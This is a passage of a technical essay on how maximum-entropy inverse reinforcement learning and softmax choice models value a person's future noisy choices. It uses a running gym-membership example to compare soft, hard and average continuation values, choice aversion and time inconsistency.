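Economists use the fitted model to predict responses to untried policies. Rust, for example, estimated what it cost a bus company to replace an engine and predicted how many engines it would buy at other prices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers estimated what car owners wanted under that tax, then calculated that cutting it and raising the tax on petrol would make most citizens better off. Anyone making such a calculation has to decide whether the unseen shocks count towards people's welfare.

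For this account to be literally true of the gym-goer, the shocks have to meet some odd conditions:

- They have to be Gumbel with the same spread in every state. Normally distributed shocks, for example, would not give the softmax rule or a simple formula for the continuation value.
- They have to be independent from one visit to the next. A cold that lasts a week breaks this.
- They have to be independent across options. If the gym has ten identical treadmills and the modeller lists each as a separate action worth 11, the soft value rises from 11.53 to 22.57 and the predicted share of skipped workouts falls from 10% to 1%. That would make sense only for a member with separate feelings about each treadmill.
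- They have to apply to every action, even one with no immediate effect, such as deciding today which of two things to receive tomorrow.

Rawat and Rust call the first two conditions restrictive but say economists accept them to keep computation manageable. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015) defend the last one on similar grounds in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*. If the shocks applied only to consumption and people knew them all in advance, a shopper's choice of tuna can size would be perfectly predictable. Letting people learn about their later tastes gradually would be more realistic but would usually leave the modeller without a formula.

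A looser version is easy to believe, though. Observers always miss some of what matters to people, and some of the behavior that looks like noise must be a response to those missed things.

### A liking for randomness

Reinforcement learning researchers have a practical reason to add entropy to a reward, since an algorithm that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. Rawat and Rust describe how soft Q-learning, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2017, rewards the algorithm for the entropy of its policy so that it keeps trying every action. The designer chooses the size of this bonus, so the equation correctly describes a machine built this way.

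A person would have to value their own unpredictability, with each unit of entropy worth 1/β in reward to them. At β = 0.2, by skipping one workout in ten, the member loses 1.10 in expected reward but gains randomness worth 1.62. The future self is again doing what it wants, but this time it has no particular reason to skip a workout on one day rather than another.

Valuing randomness in one's own choices is different from liking variety. Somebody who strictly alternates between two restaurants gets plenty of variety, but if the state records where they ate last, each choice has zero entropy. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their policy at all. Gleave and Toyer's use of the entropy bonus shows that IRL relies little on the idea that people do. They describe the demonstrator as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomising, but they include the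 bonus so that the algorithm can treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which those actions wouldn't be if the demonstrator enjoyed randomising.

Aversion to ambiguity could also plausibly produce the same behaviour. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, show that adding a term of this general kind to expected reward corresponds to ambiguity aversion in someone unsure of their own true utility. Such a person mixes between options to hedge against being wrong about what they like. That might describe a new member who doesn't yet know whether the gym suits them, but it's harder to apply to somebody on their hundredth visit.

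### A cost of choosing precisely

Careful choice takes effort, and a person who economises on effort will sometimes choose badly. To turn this into a formula, suppose that picking uniformly at random among n options is free and that any departure from uniform choice has a cost. If the cost is 1/β times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the person maximises

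$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{1/n}$$

The logarithm splits into log π(a) + log n. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the whole expression equals expected value plus 1/β times entropy, minus (log n)/β. The last part is the same for every policy, so the best policy is still softmax. What it achieves is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(a)} - \frac{\log n}{\beta}$$

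which is the soft value minus (log n)/β.

In the gym example, deciding by coin toss takes no care and yields 5.5 on average. Always exercising yields 11, but subtracting 3.47 for the care it takes leaves 7.53. Exercising 90% of the time yields 9.90, and subtracting 1.84 for care leaves 8.06, the highest net value of any exercise rate. A skipped workout is now a real mistake that the member could have avoided but reasonably didn't. The buyer expects their future self to make mistakes and to need care for whatever accuracy it has.

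Mattsson and Weibull (2002) derived softmax from a control cost of this form. Matějka and McKay (2015) reached it from rational inattention, a theory in which people choose how much to find out about their options and pay in proportion to the reduction in their uncertainty. Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2016), in *Rational Inattention Dynamics*, extended the result to sequences of choices and showed that the two theories are closely related. Their person behaves as if they first set a default, a probability q(a) for each action before learning anything about the present situation, and then paid to depart from it. For a single choice, the rule is

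$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{q(a)\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} q(a')\exp(\beta Q(s,a'))}$$

The best default equals the person's own average behaviour, which is uniform only in special cases. The default affects the values inferred from a record of choices. Suppose a member exercises on 80% of all visits and on 90% of Mondays. With a uniform default and β = 0.2, the Monday record implies that exercise is worth 11 more than going home. If the default is instead the member's average behaviour, the Monday odds of nine to one are only 2.25 times the default odds of four to one, and the difference in value is about 4.

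To explain the skipped workouts, rational inattention also requires the value of exercise to vary from day to day in a way that takes effort to notice. If exercise were worth 11 more than going home on every visit, the member would have nothing to find out and would never skip. A plain control-cost model doesn't require this variation, but it assumes that the member knows exactly which option is better and still needs effort to pick it.

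### Choices that could separate the accounts

We cannot tell from a record of single choices which account is right. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) proved this for a class of models much broader than softmax. Any model with additive taste shocks gives the same choice probabilities as some model of rational inattention whose information cost is a suitably generalised entropy, and the reverse also holds.

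Sequences of choices contain more evidence, because an early choice can determine which options the person has later. Fudenberg and Strzalecki put the accounts into one family by subtracting κ(log n)/β from the soft value of each later choice among n options. They call κ choice aversion. Setting κ = 0 gives the standard model, which fits taste shocks or a liking for randomness, while κ = 1 gives the model with a penalty for departing from uniform choice.

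In one example, a student can start work now and have one job later, or go to college and choose between two jobs later. Suppose all the jobs are equally good and college is as pleasant as work. With κ = 1, the student goes to college half the time, because a second, equally good job adds no value. With κ = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, the student goes 65% of the time, for the same reason that Ziebart's driver favoured the road that later branches. In the gym example, with the original rewards, people buy a membership 87% of the time if κ = 0 and 78% of the time if κ = 1.

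When a person prefers to make choices could also help show whether the model describes them. With κ = 0, a person choosing between future rewards prefers to decide early, because choosing is itself a benefit and they discount later benefits. With κ of 1 or more, choosing is a burden, so the person puts it off. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no data on which pattern is more common. They felt they would sometimes prefer one great option to the same option surrounded by awful ones, because choosing takes effort and they make mistakes.

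These tests assume the same κ for every person and every choice. People may also well act on reasons the analyst can't see and find information hard to acquire. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) sets out a model with both features, in which the analyst sees neither the taste shocks nor the information people acquire. To separate the two, the method uses an observable factor that changes how hard information is to acquire but doesn't change the payoffs. Its formulas also require some cases where information is easy to acquire. A gym that started posting its class timetable at the door might provide such a change. The usual IRL data set, a list of states and actions from one environment, doesn't contain one.

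### Uncertainty that belongs to the watcher

All of this may take the equation too literally. When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the number reflects the limits of the forecaster's knowledge, not a belief that the weather is random. On this view, the 90% chance of a workout likewise reflects the limits of the modeller's knowledge. The maximum-entropy principle, which goes back to Jaynes (1957), is advice to modellers, and Ziebart and colleagues presented their causal version as a framework for statistical models. The derivation doesn't rule out that the member had a definite reason for every choice, or was following a training plan that the modeller's states leave out.

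The mathematics further supports this objection. Behaviour alone does not determine the size of the soft values, because setting the reward to log π reproduces any policy π at β = 1 and makes every soft value zero. The same actions are therefore compatible with both large and zero continuation values, so we can hardly infer from them what the member expected of their future self.

The objection is sound if the modeller only wants predictions, but much weaker if someone interprets the fitted weights as what the member wants. Once the modeller fixes one reward from outside the data, such as 0 for going home, the soft values are no longer arbitrary. The continuation value is part of the Q in the likelihood, so it helps determine every other reward.

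Suppose an observer sees people buy a membership on 78% of occasions and members exercise on 90% of visits. At β = 0.2, these rates imply that exercising is worth 11 more than going home, and buying is worth 6.25 more than not buying. A modeller who uses the standard soft value puts the future value of membership at 0.9 × 11.53 = 10.37 and infers that buying costs 4.1. If the modeller instead subtracts a penalty for the future self's precision, the future value is 0.9 × 8.06 = 7.25 and the inferred cost is 1.

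The two modellers report costs that differ by a factor of four, even if both say their probabilities describe only their own uncertainty. They can't choose between these costs without asking what the later choice is worth to the person who makes it.

### Is the entropy term good for the person?

That question matters even more to anyone who wants to help the member. A trainer who could guarantee that the member exercises on every visit would remove the option of going home. With only one option left, there would be nothing to randomise over and no penalty for precision, and the shocks would average zero, so the state would be worth exactly 11.

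| What the entropy term stands for | Worth of the state with both options | Gain from the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons the watcher can't see | 11.53 | −0.53 |
| Enjoyment of randomness | 11.53 | −0.53 |
| Part of the cost of precision (uniform default) | 8.06 | +2.94 |
| The modeller's uncertainty | The model gives no answer | The model gives no answer |

The same member, with the same record, is therefore either slightly worse off or much better off with the trainer. Fudenberg and Strzalecki give a similar example of a reader choosing whether to subscribe to a magazine or buy each issue. A reader who would skip one issue in ten prefers the subscription, price aside, once κ is above about 0.15. The same threshold applies to the gym. Even a modest aversion to choosing makes the member want the trainer, because an option they rarely use provides so little benefit.

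An assistant that receives only the inferred reward function, with 11 for exercise and 0 for going home, sends the member to exercise every time. This helps if the member skips workouts by mistake. If the member skips them for private reasons, the assistant overrides those reasons on one visit in ten, leaving the member worse off by about 5.3 on average each time. The reward function omits these reasons, even though the model that produced it relied on them to explain the skipped visits.

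Rawat and Rust show how to divide a Q-value into the parts that come from observed and unobserved rewards. Buying the membership is worth 9.37 in the standard model, of which 7.91 is observed reward and 1.46 is the discounted entropy term. In their account of dynamic discrete choice, the 1.46 is reward the person expects. A modeller who treats the noise as error has no reason to count it as a benefit. Fitting the model more closely will not settle which interpretation is right.

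### Knowing every value exactly

A person who follows the softmax rule often picks the worse option, but they still have to get Q right, because the choice probabilities depend on it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Boltzmann rationality, another name for softmax choice. A learner would need a perfect estimate of its reward or value function to follow the rule perfectly, so the rule does not capture bounded rationality, which is how people with limited mental powers choose.

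Suppose the member underestimates the benefits of exercise and values it at 6 rather than 11. At β = 0.2 they will exercise on 77% of visits, and an observer who fits the standard model will infer a value of 6. The model cannot represent a wrong estimate, so the error becomes part of the inferred reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who is still discovering which films they like while a recommender system tries to learn their taste. They assume this person chooses by softmax over estimates that approach the true values over time, which allows early mistakes but requires them to shrink.

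Adding a penalty for precision doesn't remove the requirement. The model penalizes the person for attention, but not for working out exactly how much attention each choice deserves. In Steiner and colleagues' model, the person chooses the best possible plan for gathering information, taking into account how each piece will help with later decisions. That problem is harder than the one the person would face without a penalty for attention.

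To fit the maximum-entropy model, the member must also correctly predict their own later mix of choices. This is a stronger requirement than in the rule that Abdel Sadek and colleagues discuss, where Q assumes the best choice at every later step. Fudenberg and Strzalecki call a person who makes this prediction correctly dynamically sophisticated. Someone who buys a membership expecting to exercise on 99% of visits, and then exercises on 90%, does not fit the description, whether they skip exercise for private reasons, from a love of randomness or from a lack of care.

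## How does it differ from expecting a perfect future self, or one that makes costly mistakes?

Suppose a gym member exercises on 90% of visits and goes home on the rest. Someone deciding whether to buy the membership has to put a value on those future visits, and researchers use three different continuation values for this. The soft value, from the maximum-entropy model, counts the noise in later choices as a gain. The hard value ignores the noise and assumes that the person will always take the best action. The average value treats the noise as mistakes, which the person foresees and gets nothing from. With π as the softmax policy, the formulas are:

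$$V_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(a)}, \qquad V_{\text{hard}} = \max_a Q(a), \qquad V_{\text{avg}} = \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)$$

In all three models the person makes the present choice by the softmax rule. The only difference is the continuation value inside Q. With the original gym rewards and β = 0.2, they give:

| Continuation value | Worth of the state with the workout | Worth of buying | Chance of buying |
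|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 11.53 | 9.37 | 87% |
| Hard | 11.00 | 8.90 | 86% |
| Average | 9.90 | 7.91 | 83% |

The chances of buying under the soft and average models are so close that an observer would need about a thousand purchases to tell the models apart, and would also have to know in advance what buying costs.

A person who plans with the hard value expects to choose perfectly tomorrow, but will choose with the same randomness as today. The soft and average values both use the correct probabilities for later choices and differ only in the worth they assign to those choices.

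### Why the average is lowest and the soft value highest

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest item, so the average value is never above the hard value. The sum inside the soft value contains exp(β max Q) plus a positive term for every other action, so its logarithm divided by β is at least max Q. Therefore

$$V_{\text{avg}} \le V_{\text{hard}} \le V_{\text{soft}}$$

The soft value equals the average value plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice, and the entropy of a choice among n actions is at most log n. The gap between the average and soft values is therefore at most (log n)/β, which goes to zero as β goes to infinity.

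At a fixed β, all three values are equal if there is only one action, and nearly equal if one action is far better than the rest. If all n actions tie, no mistake is possible, so the average value equals the hard value. The soft value then exceeds both by (log n)/β, the largest possible gap.

Mistakes cause the largest expected loss when two actions differ in value by an intermediate amount. If the difference is d, the expected loss is d/(1 + exp(βd)), which is d times the chance of picking the worse action. As d grows, each mistake loses more but becomes less likely. At β = 0.2, the expected loss peaks at 1.39, when d is about 6.4. In the gym example, d is 11 and the expected loss is 1.10.

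### "Boltzmann" can mean any of them

Skalse and Abate call a demonstrator Boltzmann-rational if it applies softmax to the hard Q-function, and they cite Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 work on Bayesian IRL for this model. In robotics, *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) uses "Boltzmann" for a person who picks whole trajectories in proportion to their exponentiated reward, and cites Ziebart's work and Ramachandran and Amir's as examples. This is the soft model when every action has a certain outcome. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) criticises the "Boltzmann softmax operator", which is the average value.

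The term "softmax" is also ambiguous. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) uses it for the average value, while Gleave and Habryka's *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses it for the log of a sum of exponentials. Gleave and Habryka also warn that the maximum-entropy equations can have several solutions, citing Asadi and Littman. This seems to be a mix-up caused by the name, because Asadi and Littman's result is about the average value. When γ is below 1, the soft Bellman equation has a single solution, as Gleave and Toyer state in a later primer.

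A reader who wants to know which future self a "Boltzmann-rational" model assumes therefore has to look for the formula for the continuation value.

### Planning around mistakes

Evans and colleagues use the average value, which is the total utility the agent expects if it draws each later action from its own noisy choice rule. They add no bonus for entropy.

Game theorists used the same idea much earlier. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, defined the agent quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose with noise and assume that the others do too. "Agent" refers to treating each of a player's decision points as if a different agent controlled it. As *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) explains, players in this equilibrium respond to the continuation values they expect once play has reached a given point. The noise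 in later choices affects those values only by changing which payoffs the players receive.

The centipede game shows how much difference this can make. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes a version in which two players pass a tray of money back and forth until one of them takes it. At the first stage, player A can take $4 and leave $1 for player B. If A passes, B can take $8 and leave $2 for A, and the amounts keep growing. Perfect players would reason backward from the last stage and conclude that A should take the money at the first. In laboratory experiments, fewer than 10% of players in A's position take it then.

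Suppose A could take $16 at the third stage. Passing at the first stage then earns A more on average than taking, as long as B has more than a one in seven chance of passing too. A can therefore have a good reason to pass if A expects some noise in B's choices, and the two players may go on passing for several rounds. McKelvey and Palfrey found that their model could account for centipede behaviour that researchers had attributed to altruism.

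This is decent evidence that people allow for mistakes by others, though it doesn't rule out altruism. It is weaker evidence that people foresee their own mistakes, since much of A's reason for passing is what B might do.

*Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (Ke, 2018) deals with a single person who foresees their own errors. An investor, for example, may know roughly how often they invest badly and how much it costs them, and still be unable to stop. Ke's central assumption is that such a person treats a menu of options like a lottery that delivers each option with the probability that they would pick it. Together with some more standard assumptions about choice, this implies that the person values a menu at the average value of its options, weighted by those probabilities.

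### Adding a bad option to a menu

With β = 1, a state that offers a single option worth 0 has hard, average and soft continuation values of 0. If we add an option worth −1, the person will pick it 27% of the time, so the average value falls to −0.27. The hard value stays at 0, because a perfect chooser would ignore the new option. The soft value rises to log(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31.

The table shows the effect of other additions. Its last column is the soft value minus log 2, the value Fudenberg and Strzalecki assign to a two-option menu when their choice-aversion parameter κ is 1.

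| Worth of the added option | Soft | Hard | Average | Soft with κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

A disastrous option lowers the average value less than a mildly bad one, because the person hardly ever picks it. Improving every option can therefore lower the average. Ke gives the example of a menu with one option worth 2 and another that is terrible, which has an average value close to 2. If the good option improves to 2.1 and the terrible one to 1, the average drops to 1.825, because the person is now much more likely to choose the worse option by mistake.

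Ke proved that no way of valuing menus can avoid some oddity of this kind. Three properties seem reasonable for a menu of two options:

- Improving one option without making the other worse makes the menu better.
- The menu is worth no more than its better option and no less than its worse one.
- As one option becomes arbitrarily bad, the worth of the menu approaches that of the other option.

These properties cannot all hold. Suppose a menu has two options, each worth 0, so the menu is also worth 0. As one option gets worse, the menu's value must fall further and further below 0. But the third property requires the menu's value to rise back towards 0 as that option becomes terrible.

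The values in the table's columns break different rules, or the same rule in different ways. The average value can fall when the options improve. The soft value can exceed the value of the best option. The hard value stays the same when an option improves without becoming the best. With κ = 1, a terrible option lowers the value by up to log 2, no matter how obviously bad it is. This makes sense if avoiding the option takes effort, but seems wrong if anyone would dismiss it at a glance.

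### Would the person pay to remove an option?

Researchers could test these differences by having participants choose a menu first and an option from it later, and checking whether participants will give something up to have an option removed.

Removing an option always lowers the soft value, because it takes a positive term out of the sum. A soft-optimal person would therefore never give up anything to remove an option, even an awful one. Someone who plans with the hard value doesn't care whether the menu includes an option that isn't the best. Someone who plans with the average value wants to remove any option worth less than the average value of the menu without it. In the example, they would give up as much as 0.27 to remove the option worth −1.

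The same noise affects the choice of menu, so even a soft-optimal person will sometimes pick the smaller menu, and an experimenter has to compare how often people do so. If removing the option carries no penalty and there is no discounting, a soft-optimal person removes it 42% of the time, one who uses the hard value 50%, and one who uses the average value 57%. A few hundred such choices would distinguish these models if β and the worth of the options were known.

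In the gym example, a buyer faces the same kind of choice when deciding whether to get the trainer who guarantees every workout. A buyer who plans with the average value would pay up to 0.99 more for a membership that includes the trainer, while a soft-optimal buyer would want a discount of 0.47.

Ke's assumption about lotteries suggests another test, in which people choose between a menu with options worth 0 and −1 and a lottery that gives −1 with a probability of 27% and 0 otherwise. Both lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Someone who values the menu at its average outcome is indifferent between them, while a soft-optimal person values the menu 0.58 more. If the soft-optimal person's apparent mistakes have private reasons, that person is worse off when a lottery makes the same choices at random.

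Fudenberg and Strzalecki's κ covers a range of attitudes to larger menus. An early version of their work, *Recursive Stochastic Choice* (2012), had two separate rules, one with a "preference for flexibility" and an "error-averse" one that penalises undesirable additions. In the 2015 paper these became the cases κ = 0 and κ = 1. A person who has n options wants another one only if they would choose it with a probability above

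$$1 - \left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^{\kappa}$$

With κ = 0 the threshold is zero, so the person welcomes any added option. For someone who has one option and might get a second, the threshold is 29% at κ = 0.5, 50% at κ = 1 and 75% at κ = 2. The option worth −1 gets chosen 27% of the time, so only people with κ below about 0.45 want it on the menu. An analyst can narrow κ down to an interval by observing choices between several pairs of menus.

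But no single κ reproduces the average value. κ would have to be 0.84 to match it when the added option is worth −1, but only 0.06 when the option is worth −5. This is because κ penalises the number of options, while the average value depends on how likely and how bad the mistakes are. An analyst who fitted κ to somebody who simply foresees their mistakes would get a different κ from each menu.

A real person who pays to remove an option might also be trying to avoid temptation. They would then expect to want the bad option when the time comes, which is different from expecting to pick it by accident.

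### Options that are nearly the same

All these calculations depend on how the modeller counts options. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) repeats a standard example in which a traveller who likes cars and buses equally can take a car, a red bus or a blue bus. Softmax gives each vehicle a probability of one third, but most people would expect the traveller to take the car half the time, since the colour of the bus doesn't matter.

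This duplicate-option problem affects the present choice in all three models, because they all use softmax there, but it affects their future values differently. If the menu with options worth 0 and −1 gets a second copy of the bad option, the soft value rises from 0.31 to 0.55, although the person has gained nothing they could want. The average value falls from −0.27 to −0.42, because they are now more likely to pick a bad option. The hard value stays at 0. Setting κ = 1 removes the effect of copying every option on a menu, but not of copying only some of them.

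Robots that predict human movement face this problem constantly, because a person can reach for a cup in countless slightly different ways. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a person who can pass an obstacle on the left or the right by equally good paths. The usual model gives each side a probability of 50%. If the modeller adds two more paths on the right that are much like the existing one, the probability of going left falls to 25%.

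Their repair, called LESS, divides the weight of each trajectory by a measure of how many similar ones there are:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi,\xi')}$$

Here ξ is a trajectory and s(ξ, ξ') is its similarity to another trajectory ξ', which falls along a bell curve as their features differ more. Three identical paths each get a third of the usual weight, so together they count as one. For paths that are similar but not identical, the reduction in weight depends on the width of the bell curve, which Bobu and colleagues estimate from a sample of trajectories.

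An online study tested this by having people choose paths across a small grid. The first trial measured their initial preference for left or right by offering one good path on each side of an obstacle. It also included a poor path through the obstacle to check that people were paying attention. The second trial added two more good paths on the right. If people had no initial preference, the usual model would predict that 25% of them would now go left, while LESS would predict 50%. The observed split between left and right was closer to the LESS prediction. Neither model predicted people's slight preference for one of the three paths on the right.

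The study tested a single choice among complete paths, so it doesn't show what people expect of their later choices. A modeller could still put the same weights into the soft value, so that ten identical treadmills would count as one, but would have to decide which features make two options similar. This change wouldn't make the modelled person averse to mistakes, because a bad option unlike the others would still raise the soft value.

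### When more than one forecast is accurate

The average value has a further problem when a decision can repeat forever. Raising the Q of every action by at most 1 raises the hard and soft values by at most 1, but it can raise the average value by more. If exercise becomes worth slightly more, the member gains on every visit where they would have exercised anyway and also exercises more often. In the gym example with β = 0.2, a small increase in the worth of exercise raises the average value by about 1.10 times as much.

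This can make a forecast self-fulfilling. Suppose that on each visit a member either exercises, for a reward of 0.2, and keeps the membership, or quits for good, for 0. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.98. If the member expects to quit soon, the membership is worth little, so they have little reason to avoid quitting by mistake. If they expect to stay for a long time, it is worth a lot, and they almost never make that mistake. Both forecasts satisfy the equations:

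| | Pessimistic forecast | Optimistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the membership | 0.33 | 9.98 |
| Chance of exercising on each visit | 63% | 99.995% |

A third solution lies between these two, but it is unstable, so repeated calculation moves away from it. The hard and soft values each have one solution, close to 10. With the same reward function and β, a modeller who uses the average value can therefore predict either a member who quits within a few visits or one who stays for decades.

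Asadi and Littman published what they believed was the first example of a decision process with two such solutions. It has two states, two actions and a γ of 0.98. When they ran a standard learning algorithm on it with β set to 16.55, the estimates kept jumping between the two solutions and never settled. The problem may be less serious in practice. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* gives a bound on how much performance can be lost by using the average value, and reports that replacing the maximum with this average in part of training improved the test scores of some deep reinforcement-learning systems.

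A fixed last step also removes the ambiguity, since the modeller can work backward from it. In the gym example this leads to the pessimistic forecast, however distant the last visit is. Asadi and Littman instead propose the log of the mean exponential, which they call mellowmax. It always has a single solution when γ is below 1, and it is the same formula as Fudenberg and Strzalecki's value with κ = 1. But the resulting forecast is that of a person who finds it burdensome to choose precisely, and who values a menu even less than someone who only expects to make mistakes.

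## Why can random choice noise not account for time inconsistency?

In the model, someone buying a gym membership compares exercising with going home in the same way before buying as they do at the gym, whether they use a soft, hard or average continuation value. Many people instead buy a membership intending to use it, then would rather go home even though they have learned nothing new. Softmax noise can explain someone who occasionally departs from a plan, but not someone who keeps buying memberships and then mostly stays away.

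### Preferences that change on the way to the gym

Time inconsistency means ranking the same future courses of action differently as time passes, without new information. The best-known model of it is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where the constant k sets how fast the weight falls. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, so the first step of delay halves the weight, while the third removes only a quarter of what is left. Exponential discounting removes the same fraction at every step.

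Evans and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between $70 on day 7 and $80 on day 8. With k = 1, the two amounts are worth 8.75 and 8.89 on day 0, so the person prefers the $80. On day 7 they are worth 70 and 40, so the person takes the $70. Someone who discounts exponentially prefers the $80 on both days if γ is above 7/8, and the $70 on both days if γ is below 7/8.

Skalse and Abate apply the same weights to the gym, where buying costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the benefits are worth 30:

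| Course of action | Worth before buying | Worth at the gym |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Go home without buying | 0 | |

Before the purchase, the best plan is to buy and exercise, but at the gym, going home is better. The benefits come one step after the effort, so exercise is worthwhile only if their weight is more than 16/30, or 53%, of the effort's weight. This ratio is 67% when evaluated before the purchase and 50% at the gym.

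Any discount function that removes different fractions at different steps creates a similar gap, and there are always rewards that fall within it. Exponential discounting is therefore the only kind that never reverses a ranking, a result that Skalse and Abate trace to Strotz (1955). Even a person who gives full weight to the next n steps and ignores everything later is time-inconsistent.

### Three ways to plan

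When preferences change, "the best policy" no longer has a single meaning. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of planner:

- A resolute planner sticks to the ranking it had at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive planner makes the best plan by its present ranking and expects to follow it, but makes a new plan at every step. It buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated planner foresees the change and takes the best action given what it will really do later. It knows it would not exercise, so it doesn't buy.

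With exponential discounting, all three do the same thing, which is to follow an ordinary optimal policy.

Now suppose that each planner chooses by softmax at β = 1, using the values it plans with. The naive member values buying at 1 and so buys 73% of the time. At the gym, they value exercise at −1 and so exercise 27% of the time. A resolute member at the gym counts the effort as 8 and the benefits as 10, as they did before buying.

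| Planner | Chance of buying | Chance of exercising once a member |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 73% | 88% |
| Naive | 73% | 27% |
| Sophisticated | 27% | 27% |

### A limit on what noise can explain

Suppose an observer sees the naive member's choices and tries to explain them with the maximum-entropy model. The observer knows that buying costs 1 and that going home is worth 0 from either state, but doesn't know β, γ or how much the member likes exercise. No values of these three unknowns make the model reproduce the choices.

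To see why, let x be the worth of exercising at the gym, with the later benefits included, and let p be the probability of exercising. The soft value of being at the gym is

$$V = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

and the probability of going home is

$$1 - p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta x}} = e^{-\beta V}$$

Buying is worth −1 + γV. This is less than V, because V is positive and γ is at most 1. The softmax rule then gives

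$$P(\text{buy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(-1+\gamma V)}} < \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta V}} = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)} = \frac{1}{2-p}$$

With p = 0.27, the limit on the probability of buying is 0.58, but the naive member buys with probability 0.73. The limit does not depend on β, γ or x, and it would be the same for any positive price. It is also loose, since a soft-optimal person with β = 1 who exercised 27% of the time would buy at most 33% of the time.

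Buying is even less likely under the hard and average values. If p is at most 1/2, exercising is worth no more than going home, so x is at most 0. Then neither the larger of the two values nor their average can exceed 0, so buying is worth at most −1 and its probability is below 1/2.

Multiplying out the inequality gives a more intuitive version:

$$P(\text{buy}) \times (1-p) < 1 - P(\text{buy})$$

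The left side is the chance of buying and then going home, and the right side is the chance of going home straight away. Both paths end at home with no exercise, but the first wastes the price of a membership. A consistent planner, however noisy, must waste the money less often than they save it. The naive member wastes it 53% of the time and saves it 27% of the time.

This version also holds even if the record mixes people who love exercise with people who hate it. If each person in a group wastes the money less often than they save it, so does the group, even if their β, γ and taste for exercise differ. The same is true for people who plan with the hard or average value.

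More data do not help, because the limit holds even when the choice probabilities are known exactly. The soft model's closest fit predicts buying 60% of the time and exercise on 33% of visits, and the model reaches it only as β approaches zero. A typical record of 100 naive people is about 90 times less probable under that fit than under the naive model. For 1,000 people, the factor is more than 10¹⁹.

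If the watcher drops the assumption that buying has a cost, a model with an unrestricted reward can match both frequencies exactly, using a reward under which the member enjoys paying.

### Why noise cannot reverse a ranking

Softmax makes the better of two actions more likely at every β above zero. Exponential discounting shrinks the difference in value between two later options when the person considers them further in advance, but it never changes which one they prefer. If the person prefers exercise when at home, they will also prefer it at the gym, and they will exercise more than half the time. Adding noise moves that frequency towards one half but never below it.

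Only the entropy term in the soft value can raise the chance of buying the membership above one half for a person who mostly goes home. This term makes the membership attractive simply because having one adds another choice, which is why the limit for the soft model is 0.58 rather than 0.5.

Some time-inconsistent people stay within the limit. The sophisticated member buys 27% of the time and exercises 27% of the time. A soft-optimal person with β = 1.31 and γ = 1, for whom exercise is slightly worse than going home, would buy and exercise at the same rates. An observer would conclude that the sophisticated member doesn't much like exercise, although before buying, the member would love to be made to do it.

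The trainer who guarantees every workout would reveal the difference. The sophisticated member values a membership with the trainer at 1 and an ordinary one at −1. At β = 1, they would buy the first 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time. A consistent planner who usually goes home would not prefer the trainer under any of the three continuation values, because the trainer would force them to take the option they consider worse. The naive member sees no need for a trainer and values both memberships at 1.

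### A separate temperature for each state

Perhaps people choose more carefully in some situations than in others. The watcher could then use one inverse temperature β for buying and another for the choice at the gym. This removes the limit for the soft model, because the proof assumed the same β for both choices.

To fit the naive member with β = 1 for the purchase and no discounting, the gym must be worth 2 so that buying is worth 1. The member still exercises 27% of the time at the gym. Combined with the gym's value of 2, this requires an inverse temperature of 0.16 there and makes exercise 6.4 worse than going home. Exercising that often loses the member 1.7 on average, while the entropy term adds 3.7. According to this fit, people buy memberships to reach a later choice in which neither option is worth more than 0, because they will make that choice almost regardless of value.

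Making the first choice less noisy reduces the problem only a little. Even if β for the purchase is very large, the gym must be worth more than 1 to justify the price. With the hard or average value, separate temperatures don't help at all, because the gym is still worth at most 0 to someone who usually goes home.

Under the taste-shock reading, the fit would mean that the member has strong private reasons that vary greatly from visit to visit. This is possible, but an observer could check it by watching how often the member buys the membership with the trainer. That membership would be worth −7.4 to such a member, who would buy it about once in 1,600 opportunities, whereas the naive member would buy it 73% of the time.

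### Discounting choices that look biased

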